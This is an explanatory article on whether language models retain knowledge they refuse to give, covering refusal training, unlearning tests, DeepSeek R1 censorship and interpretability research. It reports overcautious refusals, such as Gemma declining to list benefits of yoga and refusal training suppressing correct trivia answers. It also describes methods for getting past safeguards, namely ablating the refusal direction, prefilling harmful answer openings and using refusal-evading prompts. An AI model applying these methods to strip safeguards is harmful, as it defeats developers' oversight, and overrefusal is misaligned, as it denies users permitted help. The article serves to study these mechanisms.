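# Whether language models keep the knowledge they refuse to share, and what fine-tuning, quantisation and distillation do to it

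## What a refusal is, and how fine-tuning, quantisation and distillation change a model

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request, as most models that the public uses sometimes do. In a safety refusal, the model declines because its developer judged an answer harmful or against policy. In a knowledge refusal, it declines because it lacks the information, or signals that it lacks it. Political censorship in a model means refusals, evasions or official-line answers on topics that a government treats as sensitive. Refusals of all these kinds can have nearly the same wording, so a user can rarely tell from the reply alone whether the model holds the answer.

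In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, along with several smaller models trained on R1's output. Volunteers have since published a compressed copy of one of these smaller models, MLX Community's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-8bit*, as two files of 5.36 and 3.17 gigabytes, which fit on an ordinary laptop. If someone downloads the files, disconnects from the internet, asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and gets a refusal, do the files contain the answer?

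R1 itself behaves this way. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked a local copy about the historical significance of the square. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." The refusal came from the model, because local copies lack the separate filter for risky conversations that DeepSeek adds to its online service (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). R1 rarely censors by refusing outright, though. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, did not flag as harmful. R1 explicitly refused only 2.7% of them and gave a stock reply favourable to China to the other 97.3%. These figures don't cover the smaller models derived from R1.

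### Weights, and where the knowledge comes from

The downloaded files hold the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine everything it does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. The model in the example has about eight billion weights. To write a reply, the program turns the user's words into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds using its own weights. Each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. A text search of the files would find no sentence about 1989. If the answer is there, it exists only as a tendency of the weights to produce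 the right words in the right context.

Training sets a model's weights in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, starts with random weights. The model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, and its weights are adjusted slightly after every error. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1 descends, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

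Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse. Developers usually begin with example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. For R1, part of that score came from a second model that DeepSeek trained on 106,000 labelled prompts to tell safe replies from unsafe ones, according to DeepSeek-AI's main paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

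Researchers generally think that models acquire factual knowledge during pretraining, because learning a fact helps a model predict text about it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) explain in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* that models encode facts that recur in the training text strongly, and rare ones weakly or not at all. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) summarises work on how models retrieve facts, suggesting that, roughly, early and middle layers gather information about the subject of a question and later layers extract the requested attribute.

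Post-training seems to leave this machinery mostly in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of the same models. The researchers gave a model a false statement, such as "Seattle is in France", and replaced one hidden state with the matching one from a true statement, such as "Paris is in France". If the model's verdict moved from false towards true, that position carried the relevant knowledge. They repeated this at every layer and word to map where the knowledge sits. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the maps before and after post-training correlated at between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements. Hidden states from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training adds new representations on top of the old. The statements were simple, covering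 cities, number sizes and translations, so the result gives little direct evidence about topics that a model has learned to avoid.

R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Open source is a stricter label that also requires the code, training data and documentation, under terms that let people use and change them. The weights are what matter for refusals, because anyone who has them can alter them.

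### Three ways to change a model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its weights somewhat but not its size or shape. It uses the same procedure as pretraining (predict, compare, adjust) on far less text. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do more of it later.

Quantisation rounds every weight in a finished model so that the model needs less memory. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, which allows 65,536 different values. Eight bits allow 256 values, and four bits allow 16. Eight billion weights fill about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At 8 bits they fill about 8 gigabytes, plus a little for the scaling factors that map the rounded values back to their proper range, which explains the file sizes in the example. In its simplest form, quantisation uses no training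 examples and nobody chooses which topics to keep or lose, so any change to the model's refusals or knowledge is a side effect of the rounding.

Distillation works on a different set of weights. It takes in a teacher model and a student model, trains the student to imitate the teacher's outputs, and returns a changed student. The teacher stays as it was. A great deal depends on where the student starts:

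- A student that starts from random numbers has to get everything from the teacher's outputs and whatever other text its trainers add.
- A student that starts from another pretrained model brings the knowledge it picked up in its own pretraining.
- A student that starts as a copy of the teacher has all of the teacher's knowledge from the outset, including anything the teacher declines to express.

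Fine-tuning and distillation overlap. DeepSeek made its small models by fine-tuning existing ones on 800,000 samples produced with R1, and used no reinforcement learning afterwards. This was ordinary fine-tuning, but it is also called distillation because another model supplied the examples.

The file in the example went through all of these steps. Meta pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's outputs, and MLX Community rounded the result to 8 bits. The file contains none of R1's weights. If it contains an account of 1989, that account most likely came from Meta's pretraining text, while a habit of refusing to give it could have come from DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. A change to the model can affect either the knowledge or the refusal without affecting the other.

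R1 has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek distilled it into six smaller models, four built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and two on Meta's Llama (8 and 70 billion). Five of the six started from base models, but the 70-billion one started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. Perplexity, an American AI search company, then retrained R1 to answer the questions it had censored, and released the result as *R1 1776*. The technology outlet eWeek reported that experts first identified about 300 topics as likely targets of censorship, and that Perplexity then built its training prompts around them. A smaller version, Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, has about 70 billion weights. Other people have published quantised copies of both.

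### Suppressed, removed or never learned

A model that fails to answer may be in one of three states. The knowledge may be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but the model does not express it. Post-training that teaches refusal could produce this state. The knowledge may have been removed, so that relearning it would take about as much training as learning it for the first time. Unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest, aims for this state. Or the model may never have learned it, either because the developer left the subject out of the pretraining text (data filtering) or because the fact appeared there too rarely for the model to learn it.

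Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a precise version of removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but nobody could work that out from general knowledge. Now imagine a world in which the answer was 1949 and the training text reflected it. Train a model in each world and apply the same unlearning procedure to both. If the two sets of weights still differ in a way that depends on the founding date, the information has survived. Write Y for the answer, θ for the weights after the original training and U for the unlearning procedure. Removal is then complete if and only if

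I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition makes no mention of the model's replies. A model could decline every question about the WHO and still fail it.

In practice, the boundaries between these states are less clear. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the text they produced, but they could still interpret those rules in text they were given. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. Fine-tuning that suppresses knowledge can therefore begin to erode it if it runs long enough.

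Weak knowledge also makes it harder to tell whether a model is withholding a fact or doesn't know it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked a Llama model for the code numbers of medical terms and sampled 50 replies for each. They counted a fact as latent if even one reply was right. A model that recalls a fact so rarely will usually get it wrong, even though nothing is suppressing it.

### The relearning test

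Researchers cannot rerun history with a different founding date for the WHO, so they usually use a relearning test instead. They fine-tune the model on the subject and compare how fast it regains the knowledge with how fast a model that never had it learns it. If the knowledge was only suppressed, it should come back quickly, because the training only has to bring out what is already there. If it was removed, relearning it should take about as long as learning it for the first time. The test therefore cannot distinguish removed knowledge from knowledge the model never had, so an observer needs to know how the model was trained to tell them apart.

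Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 800 of the medical codes and noted when it first got each one right. Latent facts took 2.9 epochs on average (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), and the others took 11.4. Common facts are more likely to be latent and might be easier to learn anyway, but latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor of how quickly the model learned a fact after the researchers allowed for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature.

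*Lost but not erased* (2026) offers a closer parallel to forgetting, from research on speech. Its "adoptee" models learned one language, then lost it after a switch to another. They relearned the lost language faster than control models did, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers, which suggests that a trace of the language had survived there.

The size of the gap varies a good deal. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports that, from a matched starting point, chess models never taught a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had once had it. In models trained on web text, where the skill was subject-verb agreement, the ratio ran from 0.8 to 2.7, so at the low end prior knowledge gave no advantage.

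A suitable comparison model is hard to obtain. Deeb and Roger point out that a count of training steps means little by itself, because no fixed threshold separates quick learning from slow. A proper control for the file in the example would require repeating Meta's pretraining without any account of 1989. Deeb and Roger avoid the need for such a control by retraining a model on some of the facts it is supposed to have lost and testing it only on the rest. One of their datasets consists of major twentieth-century events and the years in which they happened, divided into five parts, with four for retraining and one for testing. Knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so a model that improves on the fifth part must already have had those dates in its weights.

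A linear probe, which takes less compute, is a simple regression that tries to read a piece of information from the hidden states. It can miss knowledge that is in the weights but does not show up in those states. Deeb and Roger cite models on which probes did poorly even though cleverly worded prompts could still extract the knowledge. Relearning can detect knowledge that probes miss, but it can also fail, because some protective methods deliberately make fine-tuning slow or difficult. Fast recovery is therefore good evidence that the knowledge was there all along, but slow recovery may mean only that the model has become hard to retrain.

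## How a model comes to refuse, and how "I can't help with that" differs from "I don't know"

Both steps of post-training can teach a model to refuse. The example conversations used for fine-tuning include replies that decline harmful requests, and reinforcement learning scores such a refusal higher than an answer. Neither step targets the facts the model learned in pretraining.

Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a request for instructions on breaking into a house with a short refusal. Training on it makes the model more likely to begin its reply to that request with the refusal. The example doesn't contain the instructions, so it teaches the model almost nothing about how to continue if it ever started to give them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, point out that people don't naturally write examples that begin to comply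 and then refuse. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the harmful text, so training almost never penalises that text.

Some methods do train the model against harmful text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The rejected reply can be a harmful answer, and training then lowers its probability. Even then, a model can become less likely to write a passage without losing the facts in it.

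### The first words of an answer

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to the post-trained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Llama's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers began its replies with a refusal phrase and let it continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. People who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they have just declined, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

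To find out whether it works that way in practice, the researchers took harmful answers to the same requests and compared, token by token, what the base and post-trained models predicted would come next. They measured the difference with the KL divergence

D = Σ p_post(t) · log( p_post(t) / p_base(t) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token t, and p_post(t) and p_base(t) are the probabilities that the two models assign to it. D is zero when the predictions agree exactly. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, in other words, the post-trained model predicts the rest much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the opening of such an answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50%.

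D covers every token, including those that carry no information, so a low value does not prove that the model has kept any particular fact. But a low value is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal training removes the content of dangerous answers.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer training methods affect later parts of the answer too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of training with standard DPO on three models, measuring how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Over the whole reply, suppression was about three times as strong with the staged method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with standard DPO. Stronger suppression makes a refusal harder to get around, but it only measures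 how unlikely a model is to write the unsafe reply, and the model may still have the knowledge.

The internal signs of harmful content do not fade in the same way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally open an assistant's turn, inserted them partway through an answer, and read the hidden states there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart the further the answer had gone. The hidden states at the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal.

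### Base models that already refuse

Models refuse some harmful requests even before post-training. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that base models refuse a substantial share of them. In one test from 2024, three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for their post-trained versions. The test presented each request as a message to an assistant, and a base model continues text in whatever way seems likely. A refusal can be a likely continuation because an assistant in a story or a forum thread would often turn down a harmful request, and "Sorry, I can't help with that" is a common sentence online.

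Critics doubt that these models are untouched. Two of the three, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Google's Gemma 2, came out after ChatGPT, when chatbot conversations had already spread across the web. Google also filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text. For Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text and mixed in examples of instructions and replies. If it did something similar for Qwen 1.5, the "base" model had been trained on a fair amount of assistant behaviour before post-training.

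The third model, Meta's LLaMA 1, is a better test because its training text predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, so chatbot conversations leaking into the training text can't be the whole explanation. But its refusals were short and blunt, and some were statements that it did not understand the request or could not help, while its post-trained version gave long moral explanations. Some base-model responses counted as refusals may be closer to incompetence.

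Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the internal steps behind Claude's replies using features, which are patterns in the model's hidden states that correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper reports evidence that pretraining produces features for specific kinds of harmful request and that fine-tuning then combines these into a general "harmful requests" feature. On this account, fine-tuning builds refusal largely from features the model already has.

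### The refusal direction

Researchers can look for refusal in the hidden states by comparing a set R of prompts that a model refuses with a set N of prompts that it answers. At each layer ℓ they average the hidden states over each set and subtract one average from the other. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) writes this as

r(ℓ) = (1/|R|) Σ_{x∈R} h(ℓ, x) − (1/|N|) Σ_{x∈N} h(ℓ, x)

where h(ℓ, x) is the hidden state at layer ℓ for prompt x, taken at or near the last token before the reply. Differences between individual prompts tend to cancel out in the averages, leaving whatever separates the two sets consistently. In Llama-3-8B a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so r(ℓ) is also a list of 4,096 numbers. It defines a direction in the space of possible hidden states, known as the refusal direction.

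In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that this direction helps cause refusals. They studied 13 post-trained models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights and computed a direction for each from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. When they prevented a model from representing the direction, it refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests and gave unsafe answers. When they added the direction to the hidden states, the models refused harmless requests as well. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

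General ability hardly changed when the researchers removed the direction. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 79.9% before, and 90.8% on school mathematics problems, against 91.2%. However, scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because its topics, which include conspiracy theories and stereotypes, are close to those that models refuse to discuss.

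People with access to a model's weights can therefore edit out most of its refusals. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models altered this way, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

In the 2024 test of three base models, refusal directions taken from the post-trained versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 also controlled refusals in the base versions, which suggests that post-training had strengthened an existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing.

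Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and left open what the direction represents. Their harmful prompts differed from the harmless ones both in being dangerous and in being refused by the models. The subtraction cannot separate these two differences, so the direction might represent refusal, danger, or some mixture of the two.

### Several directions, and a separate signal for harm

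In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal by studying harmful requests that it accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the hidden states at the last word of the user's request and at the last of the formatting markers that follow it. At the last word, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last marker they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Harmless requests that the model refused grouped with other harmless requests at the last word and with other refused requests at the last marker.

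The researchers then computed a direction for harmfulness at the first point and one for refusal at the second. They compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The average similarity was only about 0.1 on Llama 2.

A further experiment showed that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right reply is "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No", apparently because that direction makes words of refusal more likely whatever the question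 means. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal barely changed.

Refusal itself also turns out to involve more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that control refusal instead of computing one from averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. If b₁ to b_N are directions at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

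λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ zero or greater and at least one above zero

and every direction in it affects refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the directions worked less reliably as the number of dimensions rose.

Directions at right angles can still interact as a model processes text, because each layer transforms what it receives from the previous one. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, in which blocking one direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several directions passed this test. In a small Gemma model, blocking more of them together weakened refusal further, as one would expect if they belong to separate mechanisms. The researchers trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which may have made the mechanisms look more alike than they are.

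Joad and colleagues widened the question from harmful requests to 11 categories of refusal, including requests that are too vague to answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them had nearly the same effect on whether three models refused. Adding a direction more strongly made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Some directions produced warnings about harm, while others produced confusion or a reminder that the model is not human.

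The effects of removal were less uniform. When the direction for safety refusals was removed, refusal rates stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from one category usually undid few refusals across the whole mixture, while removing one computed from all 11 categories undid 69.5% to 87.1%, depending on the model. To explain this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features drawn from a large dictionary. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a topic or style.

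These results refine the 2024 finding. A single well-chosen direction still controls much of refusal, but it summarises several mechanisms and indicates little about whether the request was harmful.

### Safety refusals and knowledge refusals compared

Researchers have mostly studied "I don't know" separately from "I can't help with that", as a matter of uncertainty and made-up answers. The two are hard to compare because the prompts that trigger them usually differ in topic and wording. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, addressed this by writing prompts in matched sets of four. In one set, the first prompt asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, which calls for a knowledge refusal. The second asks for the number of a named person who lives in the user's building, which calls for a safety refusal. Each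 has a control in nearly the same words that a model should answer, which asks for the number of the Library of Congress in the first case and of the building's management office in the second.

The researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 600 candidate pairs of refusal prompts in 20 categories and kept 213 complete sets. A set qualified only if all six test models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. Three of the models were the released, post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The other three were copies that the researchers trained further, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals, so that they knew how each copy had learned both kinds.

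For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the hidden state for the control from the hidden state for the refused prompt and averaged the result over the 213 sets. This gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, a quarter to half of the way through the network, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. The two kinds of refusal therefore share a large component. The researchers also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along the common part, but this follows from the cosines by trigonometry, so it is not further evidence.

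Linear probes provided a separate check. A probe trained to distinguish refused prompts, whether knowledge or safety refusals, from their controls scored about 0.45 higher than one trained on shuffled labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to distinguish knowledge refusals from safety refusals scored only about 0.11 higher than its shuffled version.

The overlap is lopsided, though. Son and colleagues trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other, with these results at the best-aligned layer:

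| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | Safety refusals | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Safety refusals | Knowledge refusals | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Knowledge refusals | Knowledge refusals | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Knowledge refusals | Safety refusals | 0.58 to 0.63 |

Guessing would score 0.50, so a probe trained on knowledge refusals is little use for detecting safety refusals, while one trained on safety refusals works about equally well on both. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the common component, and knowledge refusals more on a later check of whether the request is answerable. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the knowledge prompts ask about things that are invented or impossible to verify. A probe could score very well on them just by detecting an unfamiliar name, which wouldn't help it detect the refusal of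 a request for a real neighbour's phone number.

The two kinds of refusal separate most clearly near the end of the network. The researchers took the part of the knowledge direction that safety refusals do not share and measured how strongly it appeared at each layer. It stayed near zero for both through most of the network, then rose for knowledge refusals and fell for safety refusals in the last few layers. The researchers had defined this part using the final layer, which might have produced the result, but defining it using other layers gave much the same pattern.

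They also identified the words that each final-layer direction makes more likely. The common direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The direction separating the two kinds had words about availability and evidence, such as "presently" and "based", on one side and "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" on the other. Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", because the model first commits to refusing and later layers supply the reason.

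Behavioural tests gave this account some support. Adding either direction to the hidden states made the three retrained models refuse more of the control prompts they had previously answered. The effect was strongest in Llama, moderate in Qwen and weak in Gemma. In a matched example, adding only the part specific to knowledge refusals led to replies about missing information, while adding only the part specific to safety refusals led to replies about safety. The researchers measured refusal rates by counting stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "unfortunately", which would miss subtler evasions.

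The main results held in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with peak similarities of 0.78 and 0.72 and the same lopsided transfer. They also held in Qwen3.5-9B on 125 more sets derived from another prompt collection. All of these models are fairly small, and the study used only clear cases that all six original models handled as intended. None of the 20 categories covers politically sensitive history, so the study doesn't show whether a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square uses the same mechanism.

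### How a model tells a familiar name from an unfamiliar one

Fictional characters are an easy case for "I don't know", because there is no real phone number to recall. For a real person or film, something in the model has to distinguish the names it has facts about from the ones it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found signals that do this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

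The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The clearest were in the middle layers, and the same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types. In the smaller Gemma model, the "known" feature responded to Michael Jordan and the "unknown" feature to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The "unknown" features also responded more often to the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training ended.

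Google had trained the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline some questions rather than make up answers. The autoencoders came from the base model, but the features they revealed also controlled whether the chat version said "I don't know". Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent details about a made-up athlete called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

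The "unknown" feature that leads a model to say "I don't know" can also interfere with recall. A model recalls a fact about a name partly through attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Some of these heads normally pick out a fact about the name and carry it to the point where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned facts about it. A fact can therefore remain in the weights but be unavailable for that reply.

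*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar arrangement in Claude, where refusal is the default. One circuit marks names as unfamiliar and promotes declining, unless features for known names, such as Michael Jordan's, switch it off. The model can invent an answer when a name, such as that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model lacks the fact the user wants.

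The threshold for declining can also be wrong in the other direction, and post-training can move it. Son and colleagues tested their retrained models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, to choose an order of training. The results also show what happened to correct answers along the way:

| Model | Stage of training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | As released | 63.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 |
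| | After knowledge-refusal training | 51.6 | 8.7 | 39.7 |
| | After safety training as well | 57.5 | 12.0 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | As released | 68.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 |
| | After knowledge-refusal training | 53.3 | 9.2 | 37.5 |
| | After safety training as well | 67.5 | 8.8 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | As released | 45.3 | 30.3 | 24.5 |
| | After knowledge-refusal training | 43.8 | 11.0 | 45.2 |
| | After safety training as well | 44.8 | 11.6 | 43.6 |

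Knowledge-refusal training worked roughly as intended in Qwen, replacing wrong answers with refusals and leaving correct ones almost untouched. In Llama and Gemma, it also removed many correct answers. Gemma's score fell by about 15 points, then recovered almost completely after a round of training designed to teach safe behaviour and discourage needless refusals. Because that later training was not aimed at trivia, Gemma had probably kept most of the missing answers but refused as if it lacked them.

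## Evidence that refused information is still in the model

Gemma regained its missing trivia answers only after further training. Researchers can look for refused information in a model as its developer released it by trying to read the information from the hidden states, or by trying to find conditions under which the model gives the answer. They then have to work out whether the answer was already in the weights or the model made it up.

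### Reading refused answers from hidden states

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked three post-trained models for numbers that such models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the share with a criminal record. The models were the 9-billion-weight and 2-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, and Yi-6B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The average refusal rate was 63%.

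The researchers then used prompts designed to get round refusals and recorded the number each model gave. They also gave each model the sentence "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, occupation or person, and saved the hidden states at its last token. The sentence doesn't mention IQ, crime or anything else a model would refuse to discuss. If these hidden states predict the number the model gave, the model computes something closely related to the refused answer whenever the name comes up.

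The researchers made the predictions with linear probes, fitting one at each layer with the formula

ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

For occupations, A is a table with one row per occupation and one column per number in the hidden state, and y lists the answers the model gave. The result, ŵ, holds one coefficient per column. To predict the answer for a new occupation, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its coefficient and adds up the products. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, more than there are occupations, so an ordinary regression could fit the known answers perfectly without finding any real pattern. The term λI (a constant, λ, times the identity matrix) reduces this risk by penalising large coefficients. The researchers also scored each probe on examples they hadn't used to train it.

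They measured success with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions and answers rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. For occupations, the correlations in the 9-billion Gemma model were mostly around 0.7, and some exceeded 0.9. A correlation of 0.7 means that the predictions account for about half of the variation in the answers. Correlations were lower in the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. Results were best on average for countries, and the correlation for a country's average IQ exceeded 0.8 across the models. Each figure comes from whichever layer performed best, so it slightly overstates the probes' performance.

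The larger Gemma model rarely withheld some of the answers. It declined to estimate average IQ for 80% of occupations, but the share of women for only 10%, and it never declined to estimate yearly income.

To find out whether the information came from pretraining, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the base versions of the same models, which answered without special prompts, and applied them unchanged to the post-trained versions. On many attributes, the base-model probes predicted the post-trained model's answers about as well as probes trained directly on that model. Post-training had apparently changed this part of the hidden states very little. On other attributes the base-model probes did much worse, especially for political leaders and invented people.

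A third experiment tested whether the same information affects other judgements. The researchers drew 15,000 pairs of occupations, asked the model which of each pair had more of some attribute, and converted its choices into a score s for each occupation. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing occupation i over occupation j is

P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

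In the larger Gemma model, the probe's predictions and these scores ranked occupations similarly, with rank correlations above 0.7 for IQ and for the share of women. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that models actively use the information, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Models typically refuse such comparisons too, so the researchers again relied on a prompt that gets round refusals. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can also find information that a model doesn't use for its task. A more direct test would be to change the hidden states and check whether the comparisons also change.

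### What the probe is picking up

A probe's success may reflect its own learning more than the model's knowledge. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on a control task that it can solve only by memorising. A trustworthy probe does well on the real task and badly on the control.

The invented people serve as a rough control, because no model can have stored the weekly alcohol consumption of someone who doesn't exist. The prompts that got round refusals still produced numbers for these people, so a prompt that defeats a refusal can get a made-up answer as easily as a remembered one. The probes mostly did poorly on invented people, which suggests that they were not just fitting whatever number a model produced.

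They also did poorly on political leaders, who are real people whose heights and numbers of children are often on record. But a failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes.

Many of these questions also have no right answer, which is a harder problem. Nobody has a reliable figure for the average IQ of florists, for example. Shrivastava and Holtzman used the models' own answers as labels and don't claim that those answers are true. A model might have no stored figure and estimate one each time from what it associates with the job, such as years of schooling or social standing. A probe could predict that estimate from the same associations, and the base model would arrive at a similar estimate, so the main result and the transfer result would both look the same as if the figure were stored.

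There are signs that the models confabulated some answers, making them up to suit the prompt. When the researchers took hidden states from the refusal-evading prompt instead of the harmless sentence, most correlations rose, and with one of their two prompts nearly all rose by more than 0.1. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but consider the increases small enough to suggest that most of the information was there beforehand.

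*Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models to estimate economic statistics from language models' hidden states, using a few dozen labelled examples. The estimates were often closer to the real figures than the language models' written answers, particularly for less common statistics, in models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Language models don't refuse these questions, but the result shows that hidden states can carry information about true values that is missing from the replies.

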